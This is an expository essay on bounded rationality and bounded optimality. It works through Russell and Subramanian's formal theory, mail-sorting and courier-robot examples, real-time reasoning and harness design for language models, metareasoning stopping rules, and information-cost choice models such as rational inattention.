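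The best argument for the optimisers is that assuming optimisation restricts which models economists can use. Rubinstein, who wants models with explicit procedures, concedes that infinitely many such models are plausible, and that an economist who gives up rationality may have no good way to choose between them. In 1998 he found it hard to name any work without full rationality that was as rich as the standard models. Shortlisting and limited attention partly answer this worry, since economists can test both against people's choices. But the tests use only the choices, not how people made them, so these are "as if" models too. A courier who flipped a mental switch whenever the tunnel shut would pass the same tests as one who compared queues and tolls.

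Experimenters can learn more about the procedure people use by changing how hard it is to follow. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2022) gave people simple tasks in which the best rule required keeping track of past events. Most people used simpler rules with fewer states, which often made them do worse. When a computer did the tracking for them, they switched to the complex, optimal rules. An economist who had fitted a utility function to the first set of choices, without including the effort of remembering, would not have predicted the switch. An economist who treated memory as a constraint could have predicted it, but only with some idea of the procedure people were using.

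## What is the best an agent can do on a given machine?

An economist watching Banovetz and Oprea's subjects wants to know which procedure they use, while a designer has to choose a procedure for a machine whose speed and memory are fixed.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives a precise version of this problem and defines bounded optimality as the property of running the best program for the machine. This is still instrumental rationality, because the designer's performance measure determines which program is best, but the definition also includes the machine.

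### From an environment to a program

The theory builds up to a bounded-optimal program in five steps. The courier robot can illustrate each of them.

1. The environment is a set of possible states with a starting state and two functions. One function gives the next state from the current state and the robot's action. The other gives what the robot observes in each state, which may be only part of what is going on. The robot's camera shows the street in front of it but not the bridge.
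2. The agent function f has to give an action at every instant, though this can be a null action. If the robot is still working out its route, it stands at the junction, and its agent function assigns "do nothing" to those instants.
3. The architecture M is a fixed interpreter that runs a program one time step at a time. At each step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. It can execute only so many instructions per step.
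4. The program l is one of the programs that M can run, a set written L(M). Running l on M produces exactly one agent function, Agent(l, M).
5. The performance measure U gives a score to the whole history of states that results. The program need not contain any representation of U.

Some agent functions don't correspond to any program on the machine. The ones that do are the feasible agent functions:

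Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L(M)}.

Feasibility is much stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible on M only if a program on M returns that output at the right moment. For example, the rule "set off at once by the fastest route" is easy to compute from a map and a timetable, but a robot that needs a minute to find that route cannot follow the rule, because it would leave a minute late.

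The designer usually doesn't know exactly which environment the robot will face, so let E be a set of environments and p(e) the probability of each. The value of a program is its average score:

V(l, M, E) = Σₑ p(e) · U(the history that Agent(l, M) produces in e).

A bounded-optimal program has the highest value of any program in L(M):

l* ∈ argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L(M).

Perfect rationality is defined in the same way, except that the maximum is taken over all agent functions, including those no machine could implement. Only finitely many different programs can fit on a machine with finite memory, so at least one of them must be the best. Bounded optimality is therefore always achievable on such a machine, although perfect rationality usually is not.

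### Why the choice is among programs

Russell and Subramanian use chess to explain why they maximise over programs rather than actions. Suppose an ordinary personal computer plays human grandmasters under tournament rules, and the performance measure is the number of points it wins. A perfectly rational player would make the best possible move every time. The full minimax search is easy to program, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program would lose its first game when its clock ran out, so it implements a terrible agent function.

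A program like this has calculative rationality: it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian say that most theoretical work in AI had aimed at this property. Its weakness is that the choice may no longer be right when the program returns it. For example, the bridge may be the fastest route when the courier robot starts thinking, but if the robot takes a quarter of an hour to prove this, the bridge may have been raised in the meantime.

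Language models have a milder form of the same problem. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) points out that most work on agents built from these models assumes that the world does not change until the agent acts. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by running the same video games with and without a pause while the model was thinking. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster model called Jev in five of the six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In Snake, the snake moved every 0.67 seconds, so even a response that took 0.8 seconds could arrive too late.

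One possible fix for calculative rationality is to have each decision account for the time and computation that thinking takes. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971, and Russell and Subramanian call the result metalevel rationality. For each decision, a metalevel rational agent carries out the best combination of computations and action, where the computations must select the action. In chess with a time limit per move, it would examine exactly those positions that lead it to the best move it could find in time. But working out which positions those are also takes computation, and can be harder than choosing the move. So metalevel rationality, like perfect rationality, can require behaviour that no program can produce.

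Designers write a program that produces all of the agent's actions and computations, rather than choosing them one at a time. If the chess computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, it can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess. Of those that do, one or more will win the most points on average against the grandmasters, and these are the bounded-optimal programs.

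Because a single program has to deal with every situation, the best one may choose badly in some of them. A chess program might do best overall by never looking more than a certain number of moves ahead, and still lose a game that a slightly deeper search would have saved. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) draws on Simon's bounded rationality and proposes judging AI agents' decisions by the information, time and resources available when they made them. This standard applies to one decision at a time, so it could count the losing move as a mistake if the machine had time to spare. Under bounded optimality, the move is a mistake only if another program on the same machine would have scored better across all the games.

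Restricting the set of programs can also change what counts as good behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists if both players are finite automata and their number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Salant's search for the best rule that an automaton with K states can follow is a similar problem, which limits memory but not time.

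### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian could not identify the best chess program, so they solved a smaller problem involving a mail-sorting machine. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has finished with the current one, the letters jam.

The machine has a set of decision procedures, each with a quality and a running time. Quality is the expected reward for acting at the start on the procedure's recommendation, which we can think of here as the chance of choosing the right bin. The paper's example has three procedures, which we can call quick (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), medium (0.5, 5 seconds) and slow (0.7, 7 seconds). A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time is up or the list is finished, the machine follows the best recommendation it has so far.

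Suppose first that the next letter always arrives after a known time, which sets the deadline. A program's value is the highest quality among the procedures it finishes by then, so the designer should install the best single procedure that fits. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the best choice is medium, with a value of 0.5. Running quick first would delay medium's finish to 7 seconds, so the machine would have to use quick's lower-quality answer. With a deadline of 7 seconds, the best choice is slow on its own.

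Now suppose there is no deadline, but each second costs c. The machine runs the whole list and uses only the best answer, so a second procedure adds to the cost for nothing. The best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest value of

quality − c × running time.

If c is 0.05, quick is worth 0.10, medium 0.25 and slow 0.35. Running all three would take 14 seconds and be worth 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. All three procedures happen to produce 0.1 of quality per second, so slow is best whenever c is below 0.1. At 0.1 all three are worth zero, and above that each has a negative value.

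Lists of several procedures become useful when the deadline is uncertain. The machine gets a signal when the next letter arrives, and has to act at once on the best answer it has. Let Qᵢ be the highest quality among the first i procedures in the list. The value of the program is

V = Σᵢ Qᵢ × P(the deadline comes after procedure i finishes but before procedure i + 1 does),

and for the last procedure in the list, the probability is simply that the deadline comes after it finishes.

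Take a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and a program that runs quick, medium and slow in that order. They finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30% chance of falling between 7 and 10, and it always comes before slow can finish. So

V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.25.

The same calculation gives the value of every other list in order of increasing quality, and shows what happens under two other deadline patterns.

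| Program | Deadline uniform on 0–10 s | Deadline uniform on 0–20 s | Deadline at 4 s or 10 s, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| medium | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| slow | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.35 |
| quick, medium | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| quick, slow | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.45 |
| medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.25 |
| quick, medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.435 | 0.35 |

Four programs tie for the best score in the 0–10 column. If the machine runs quick before medium, it has an answer worth 0.2 between seconds 2 and 5, when it would otherwise have none. But medium's answer then arrives at second 7 instead of second 5, and for those two seconds the machine is 0.3 worse off. The gain (3 × 0.2) equals the loss (2 × 0.3).

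In the last column, running a list of procedures, quick and then slow, scores 0.45, while no single procedure scores above 0.35. The list does better because it gives the machine an answer to fall back on if the deadline comes early and a good answer if it comes late.

The example also shows that a bounded-optimal program can do badly on a particular letter. Running the medium procedure alone is optimal for deadlines between 0 and 10 seconds, but if the next letter comes after 4 seconds, the machine has no answer, while the quick procedure would have produced one.

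With more procedures, the designer needs a better method than listing every program. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal list that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, which leaves 2ⁿ lists to consider for n procedures. For 40 procedures, that is still about a trillion. Their algorithm builds the best list step by step, in time proportional to n² times the total running time of the procedures. If the 40 procedures take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, that is roughly a million steps.

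They tested such a list in a simulation, using 40 neural networks that became more accurate the longer they ran. On the same hardware, the best list beat the best single network by about 7% when letters arrived every 10 seconds on average. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

### Programs that work under any time pressure

An exactly optimal program can stop being optimal after a small change to the machine. Computer scientists have the same problem with ordinary algorithms and deal with it by ignoring constant factors. They care whether a sorting method's running time grows like n² or n log n, but not whether one version is twice as fast as another.

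Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that runs k times as fast. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal on M if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

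The program can match any rival on hard enough problems if it runs on a machine k times faster. The same k must work for every rival and every level of complexity in that range. When only correctness and running time matter, this definition is the same as the usual definition of an optimal algorithm.

The constant k matters a great deal. With k equal to 10⁵⁰, the definition taken literally would accept a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless k were enormous". An average-case version of the definition uses expected value instead of the worst case.

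Their main result with this definition is a way to build one program that copes with any kind of time pressure. Let ε be a time shorter than any procedure takes. The designer finds a good program for a deadline of ε, another for 2ε, another for 4ε, and so on. The universal program runs them one after another. Russell had developed this construction earlier with Shlomo Zilberstein.

If each of these component programs is exactly optimal for its own deadline, the universal program needs a machine four times as fast. The reasoning goes as follows:

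1. The components up to the one for deadline 2ʲε take at most ε + 2ε + … + 2ʲε on the original machine, which is less than 2ʲ⁺¹ε. On a machine four times as fast, they take less than 2ʲ⁻¹ε.
2. Suppose the deadline falls at some time t between 2ʲ⁻¹ε and 2ʲε. A rival on the original machine can't have a better answer at t than the component that is optimal for 2ʲε, since that component had at least as long to work.
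3. On the faster machine, the universal program has already finished that component before t. So its answer is at least as good as the rival's.

The factor of four combines a factor of two for running all the earlier components and another factor of two for deadlines that fall between two powers of 2. If the components are only asymptotically optimal, with constants kⱼ, the required speed-up is at least 4 × max kⱼ.

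If ε is 1 second for the three mail-sorting procedures, the best choice is to run nothing for a 1-second deadline, quick for 2 or 4 seconds, and slow for 8 seconds. The universal program therefore runs quick twice and then slow. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the one from running quick and then medium on the original machine, which reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7.

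The guarantee is less impressive if the designer can't buy the faster machine. On the original machine, with a deadline uniform on 0–10 seconds, the universal program finishes the slow procedure only after 11 seconds and scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On the faster machine, it scores 0.55, slightly below the 0.58 of the best program for that machine. The designer gives up some performance but doesn't have to know the deadline pattern.

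The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program stops when the signal arrives. If each second of delay lowers utility and no signal comes, it needs an aspiration level, which the designer calculates from the size of that loss. Simon's satisficing is therefore part of an optimal design here.

### What the optimum depends on

A bounded-optimal program is the best one for a particular machine and a particular set of environments, and changing either can make it a poor choice. In the table above, quick followed by medium is optimal when deadlines fall between 0 and 10 seconds. If the post office halves the rate of mail so that deadlines fall between 0 and 20 seconds, the same program scores 0.375 and the best ones score 0.455. A chess program that is optimal against grandmasters may not be optimal against beginners.

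This seems to be a fact about design problems rather than a flaw. A designer has a particular machine and particular customers, so a program that is best for some other machine is not much use. Some programs also do well across a range of conditions. For example, running medium and then slow is optimal for both uniform deadlines in the table, although it does badly when the deadline is either 4 or 10 seconds.

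Asymptotic optimality reduces the dependence further. It allows for differences in speed, its worst-case version doesn't need probabilities for the environments, and the universal construction removes the need to know the time pressure. A designer still has to say which environments the agent might face. Russell and Subramanian speculated that asymptotically optimal designs would stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machines, except those so small that a little more memory changes the best design or so powerful that they can compute the ideal action.

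For the mail sorter, their proofs cover only lists made from a given set of procedures, not every program the machine could run. A programmer who wrote a better postcode reader for the same chip could beat their optimal list. Nobody has shown what the best possible program is for a mail-sorting chip, or for a harder task such as chess.

### Finding the program

Finding an optimal program may be harder than the task it is meant to perform. John Binder showed that even for the mail sorter, an algorithm may need exponentially many questions to find the best list if it can learn about the deadlines only by asking how likely they are to fall before given times. Russell and Subramanian call strict bounded optimality a difficult goal for larger sets of programs.

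In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) judge bounded optimality to be arguably the best of four goals for an artificial agent, ahead of perfect rationality, calculative rationality and Simon's satisficing. It beats satisficing almost by definition, because a bounded optimal program must do at least as well as any satisficing program that runs on the same machine. But they agree that bounded optimality is often hard to attain, and report that Zilberstein thinks metareasoning, in which the agent decides what to compute while running, is more promising in practice.

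One reply is that the designer does the hard work only once, and can do it on a bigger machine with no deadline. Chess programmers have long done this for endgames with few pieces. Working out the result of every such position takes an enormous amount of computation, but a chess program can then look up the answer almost instantly. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, formally defines "acquisition depth" as the least work needed to produce a system with a given capability, and measures the work of using that capability separately. A capability can have a very high acquisition depth and still take very little work to use.

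Pan and colleagues did something similar with their games. GPT-6.1-sol was too slow to play, so they had it study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. Jev then played alone, at its usual speed, and its average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19.

Designers can also settle for a program that is nearly optimal. Russell and Subramanian consider a mail sorter that has to learn its procedures from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, then with high probability the program built from these procedures falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

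Training can find better programs in much less tidy settings. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake. The games advance after the model has produced a fixed number of tokens (pieces of text). If the model is still reasoning, the game records a null action, as in Russell and Subramanian's definition. A version trained in games that waited for it to finish reasoning lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. On the Snake tasks used in training, with 50 tokens per move, it earned 0.02 of the possible reward. Training in games that did not wait raised this to 0.55. It reached 0.85 when the model could also see the game change while it was reasoning and the training started slowly and sped up.

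All these versions started from the same model and had the same number of tokens per move, so the improvement came from how they had learned to use those tokens. Schneider and colleagues also trained a version that answered without reasoning. It earned less than the versions trained to reason under time pressure, even when time was very short. The best policy they found for these games was to reason, but only briefly when a car was coming.

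### Programs built around a language model

A language model usually runs inside a larger program, called a harness, that controls what input the model gets, what information is kept from earlier steps, which tools the model can use and when to retry. Training a model is expensive, so developers often leave the model as it is and improve the harness. The model then corresponds to Russell and Subramanian's machine, and the harness to their program.

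Several papers from 2026 set up the problem almost as Russell and Subramanian did, though not all use the term "bounded optimality". *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) defines the value of a harness as the expected success of a fixed model using it on new tasks. Lehmann and Vahdati's *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) cites Russell and Subramanian for the view that capability belongs to the whole system. It keeps the model fixed and reports the harness's score along with the costs of developing and running it.

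The harness makes a large difference to how well an agent performs. Lehmann and Vahdati study ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must discover the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on the public games with a simple harness, and 100 with harnesses that people helped to develop. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that a small model matched a large one at 8% of the cost after an automated search changed the small model's harness. The new harness gave the small model a fixed plan and fewer tools, and kept it from getting stuck in loops.

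*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits of the feasible set by asking what no harness can do. The paper keeps the model fixed and counts how often the harness calls it, how much the harness moves in and out of memory, and how often the harness checks the results. One task is to follow a chain of k references through a table with n entries, where each entry gives the next one to read. A harness that can jump to any entry needs k reads. A harness that has to scroll through the table, reads only the entries on the chain, and always gets the right answer needs a number of moves proportional to k × n on average. For 100 references in a table of 1,000 entries, the paper's bound is at least 1,170 moves, however well the harness is designed.

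Zhao and colleagues also derive a formula for the best interval at which a harness should check the model's work. Checking after every step uses too many resources, while checking rarely means redoing a lot of work after each error. They tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra, varying the resources each check required, and in every case it gave the interval that worked best.

Outside such special cases, developers have to search for a good harness, and their own resources are limited too. *HarnessFlow* (2026) studies how best to use a fixed number of tests, since the number of possible harnesses is unlimited and testing even one means running the agent on whole tasks. The best harness may be well defined, but the search will usually end before finding it.

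Testing on a few tasks can also mislead the designer. Sunehag describes a search that tries every short routine on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that needs the least total work. One of the candidates is to try every possible answer, so the routine it keeps never needs more total work than that on the training tasks, but it may still be no help on other tasks.

Lehmann and Vahdati had language models write their own harnesses in 27 separate runs and revise them twice after seeing how the harnesses did on five games. The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. On average, the two revisions raised the score by 8.42 points on those five games but by only 2.80 points on twenty others. The second figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The models also changed the harness every time, even when the old version was better. If they had kept whichever version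 scored best on the five games, the gain on the other twenty would have been 4.53 points.

Such failures don't affect Russell and Subramanian's definition, because whether a program is optimal doesn't depend on how anyone found it. But a designer who can test only a few programs on a few tasks can't tell whether a program is bounded-optimal, only that it did better than the others in those tests.

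## What changes when thinking has a price?

Thinking counts against a bounded-optimal program only through its results, such as a late parcel or a jammed letter. Another approach subtracts a penalty for thinking itself from the utility of the resulting decision. Economists and agent designers both use this approach, sometimes with the same equation.

### Type II rationality

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts, I. J. Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to follow. He later used the term "type I rationality" for ordinary maximisation of expected utility. He defined type II rationality, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality, as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

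The courier robot must choose between the tunnel, which takes 20 minutes, and the bridge, which takes 10 minutes if it is down and 40 if it is raised. The bridge has an 80% chance of being down, so that route takes 16 minutes on average. Suppose the robot could work out for certain from its harbour data whether the bridge will be down, but the calculation takes t minutes. It would then choose the faster route, for an average journey of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 minutes. The calculation shortens the journey by 4 minutes on average, so a type II rational robot does it only if t is less than 4. A type I rational robot never has to decide whether to calculate, because the theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its data.

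*Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989) defines the expected value of computation as this kind of difference, the gain in the decision's utility minus the loss from the extra computation. Simple subtraction works only when the gain and the loss are additive, as minutes saved and minutes spent are. If the customer cared only whether the parcel arrived by noon, three minutes of thinking would not matter at ten o'clock but would matter a great deal at ten to twelve.

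Type II rationality leads to a regress. The robot had to do some arithmetic to learn that the calculation was worth spending up to 4 minutes on. That arithmetic also takes time, so the robot should first have calculated whether to do it, but that calculation takes time too, and so on. Savage suspected that including the effort of thinking in a decision would lead to paradox, and he was right if the agent must justify every step by a calculation. At some point the agent has to start or stop thinking without having calculated whether it should.

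In practice, this regress is a smaller problem than it might seem. It only prevents the agent from guaranteeing, by its own calculation, that it has thought in the best possible way. The robot's arithmetic takes a fraction of a second and can save minutes, so it is worth doing even if nobody has shown that it is the best use of that fraction of a second. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer choose the whole program in advance. They note that type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide for an agent built to make one decision in one situation.

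An agent that controls its own thinking, however roughly, is doing metareasoning. In *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) illustrate the need for it with MYCIN, an early computer program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If identifying an infection with certainty takes 48 hours, MYCIN can't decide sooner, but a doctor often has to start treatment on early signs of bacterial growth.

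### When to stop

Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general rule for such cases in 1991. The agent stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this value as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) applies this rule to agents that think by running simulations. Suppose the courier robot must choose between an old road, on which half of all parcels arrive on time, and a new road it knows nothing about, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A parcel is worth 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late. The robot can simulate deliveries by the new road, but each simulation reduces its payoff by c. After s successes and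 f failures, it estimates the new road's success rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

1. At the start, both roads are worth 0.5.
2. A simulated success would raise the estimate for the new road to 2/3, and the robot would take it. A failure would lower the estimate to 1/3, and the robot would take the old road, which is still worth 0.5.
3. The two results are equally likely, so after one simulation the robot can expect 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.583. The simulation is worth running if it costs less than 0.083.
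4. Suppose it is a success. A second success would raise the estimate to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, level with the old road. Neither gives the robot a reason to switch, so one more simulation by itself is worth nothing.

If each simulation reduces the robot's payoff by c = 0.05, the robot should run one and then act. Hay and colleagues prove that when the known option is worth λ, the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 2 in this case.

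At a price of 0.01 the limit is 22, and stopping at step 4 would be a mistake. Two failures in a row would lower the estimate to 2/5, and the robot would switch to the old road. Suppose it plans to run one more simulation, and another if that one fails. This plan adds 0.017 to the expected value of the decision and costs 0.013 on average, so the robot should continue.

A robot that considers only one computation at a time would miss this. Hay and colleagues call its rule the myopic policy and prove that it may stop computing too early but never continues when the best policy would stop. The rule takes little computation to apply, which makes it a reasonable way out of the regress.

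Hay and colleagues found a case in which an agent should sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose the robot knows that the new road's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3. Whenever the simulations have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, the robot is exactly as uncertain as it was at the start. If a simulation was worth the price then, another is worth the price now, because the robot can't recover what it has already spent. The number of simulations therefore has no fixed limit, although the average is finite and the robot is certain to stop eventually.

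The value of thinking about an option also depends on the other options. In another of their examples, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out the value of either subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If a third option is known to be worth 0, the agent should investigate A first, for an average payoff of 1.05 instead of 1.01. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with B, for an average of 1.20 instead of 1.14. Learning B's value is more useful in this second case because the agent can fall back on the third option if B turns out to be worth only 0.25.

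Hay and colleagues used these ideas to improve programs that play the board game Go by simulating many continuations. A popular method for choosing which moves to simulate comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every pull costs money, so it tends to avoid moves that look bad so far. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The slot-machine method also has no rule for when to stop. Programs played better with Hay and colleagues' rules, which estimate how much each simulation will improve the decision.

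### Choosing a program and paying to run it

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, put a price on whole programs. Their agent chooses a Turing machine, which is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Let t be the machine's input and s the state of the world. Machine M then produces the action M(s, t) and has complexity C(M, s, t). The agent chooses the machine with the highest expected utility,

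EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over all states and inputs. Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or even how hard the program is to think of.

In the main example, someone shows the agent a number and asks whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. The agent has no computer. The standard theory assumes that the agent knows the answer, because it follows from arithmetic, so the agent would never pass. Most people would pass on any large number, and in this model they may be right to. The best machine might run a quick test and pass if the test gives no answer within a short time.

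Without some care, the model gives trivial answers. If the agent chose its machine after seeing the number 7,919, the best choice would be one that prints "prime" and halts, since 7,919 is prime and no machine could be faster. But the agent doesn't know that this machine is right. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain that the model therefore lets the agent give positive probability to "impossible" states, in which 7,919 is not prime or a program finishes sooner than it really would. Savage's bettor could likewise give each possible value of the remote digit of π a probability of 1/10 and decide that working it out isn't worth the effort. The drawback is that her beliefs no longer have to be consistent with mathematics, so the theory constrains them less.

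This model can also put a value on help with thinking. In standard decision theory, information is valuable only if it changes the probabilities of events that matter to the decision. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe containing a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Learning the first 20 digits does not change the probabilities the agent assigns to the secret number, so by the standard calculation they are worth nothing. But without those digits the agent has about one chance in a million of opening the safe, worth about 95 cents, and with them it is sure to succeed.

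They define the value of computational information as

E[expected utility of the best machine after learning it] − expected utility of the best machine now.

Being told the digits of the combination is worth nearly $1,000,000. The same calculation can be applied to being told a fast and reliable method for a version of the prime number problem in which the number is below 2⁴⁰, a correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. If all numbers in the range are equally likely, the method isn't worth much, because fewer than 4% of them are prime and the agent already earns close to 10 by always answering "not prime". If the number is as likely to be prime as not, the method is worth close to 9, because without it the agent can do little better than pass.

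Halpern and Pass also use the model to explain some behaviour that psychologists describe as bias. Suppose a person receives a series of clues that each take some effort to interpret. Once another clue is unlikely to change her mind, she stops paying attention, so her early impressions count for more than later evidence. Two people who start with slightly different opinions can even end up further apart when given the same evidence. If the early clues favour one side, the person who already leaned that way may become confident enough to stop, while the other keeps reading and finds that the later clues favour the opposite side.

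### Paying for information

Running time and memory depend on the machine. A more abstract approach penalizes the agent for the information it processes, regardless of how it does so. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change in probabilities. Before thinking, the agent would choose option x with probability p₀(x), which we can think of as its habit. After thinking, it chooses x with probability p(x).

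If the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the result was beforehand, is higher for less probable results, and adds up over successive steps, then it must be −(1/β) · log(probability), where 1/β is the price of a unit of information. For example, singling out one of eight equally likely options costs three times as much as singling out one of two, just as it takes three yes-or-no questions instead of one.

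The agent chooses the probabilities p that maximise its expected utility minus the cost of moving away from its habit:

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The solution takes a few lines.

1. Let q(x) = p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) over all options. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities q add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(x) = (1/β) · (log[q(x)/p₀(x)] + log Z).
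3. Put this into the expression that the agent maximises, and it becomes (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)].
4. The agent can't change log Z. The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same. The agent therefore does best by setting p equal to q.

So the probability of choosing an option is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)), its prior probability times an exponential function of its utility. The table shows the result for two options with utilities 1 and 0.

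| β | Chance of choosing the better option, if habit gives each 50% | Information processed (bits) | Expected utility minus cost | Chance of choosing the better option, if habit gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.62 | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 69% |

When β is 0, the penalty on using information is infinite, so the agent follows its habit. As β grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the better option, and in the limit it always chooses it. The last column shows that a bad habit is hard to overcome. If β is a large negative number, the agent nearly always chooses the worst option, like the courier robot with the sign error.

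An agent that solved this problem before every choice would face the regress again, since maximising utility minus a cost is harder than maximising utility alone. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent must not reason about its own limits. It searches at random, remembers the best option it has found, and takes that option when its resources run out. They compare this to drawing numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back and keeping track of the highest number. The number of draws plays a similar role to β, and an observer of many such searches will see choice probabilities much like those in the formula.

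This explains how a simple agent could behave as the formula predicts, but not why it should stop at the right moment. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, the agent draws balls numbered from 1 to 10 at a cost of 0.02 per draw, and the best number of draws is about 35. If the agent can't work that out, someone else has to set the limit, or the agent has to learn it from experience.

### One formula for people and machines

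Economists obtained almost the same formula from the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced to describe people who ignore some available information because they have better uses for their attention. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), a person knows which options she has but not what each is worth. Before choosing, she can ask any yes-or-no questions, at a cost proportional to the expected number she asks. Her best strategy is to choose option i with probability proportional to wᵢ · exp(vᵢ/λ), where vᵢ is the option's true value and λ is the price of information. This is Ortega and Braun's formula with λ in place of 1/β.

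The weights w also have a different source. Ortega and Braun take the agent's habit as given, but in Matějka and McKay's model the weights result from the person's own best strategy. In their bus example, a commuter can take a train worth 0.5 to her, or a bus that is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). If λ is 0.5, her best strategy gives both options equal weight, and she takes the bus 73% of the time when it is fast and 27% of the time when it is slow.

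Now the company adds a second bus, which she knows is as fast as the first but a different colour. If each of the three options had the same weight, her chance of taking some bus when the buses are fast would rise to 84%. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu criticised the standard version of the formula for this kind of result, because a second colour shouldn't make anyone more likely to travel by bus. In Matějka and McKay's model, the commuter ignores the duplicate, so her chance of taking a bus stays at 73%. Adding an option that isn't a duplicate can make her more likely to choose one of the old ones, because it can change what is worth finding out.

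Economists use the formula to explain how people choose, such as why someone pays more attention when more money is at stake. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect on her choices as dividing the price of information by ten. Ortega and Braun also use it to design agents, and they let the designer set one β for the robot's actions and another for the events it can't control. A very large β for actions and a β of 0 for events gives an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. A negative β for events makes the robot act as if the world were somewhat hostile. It then values an uncertain prospect at

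(1/β) · log Σ p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)),

which is below the average. The bridge takes 16 minutes on average, but if β is −0.1 and utility is minus the number of minutes, the robot treats it as if it took 25.7 minutes and chooses the tunnel. If β is an extremely large negative number, the robot considers only the worst case, which is 40 minutes.

In this use, β sets how cautious the robot is, and the robot may have plenty of computing power. The same number can therefore represent a person's limited attention or an engineer's preference.

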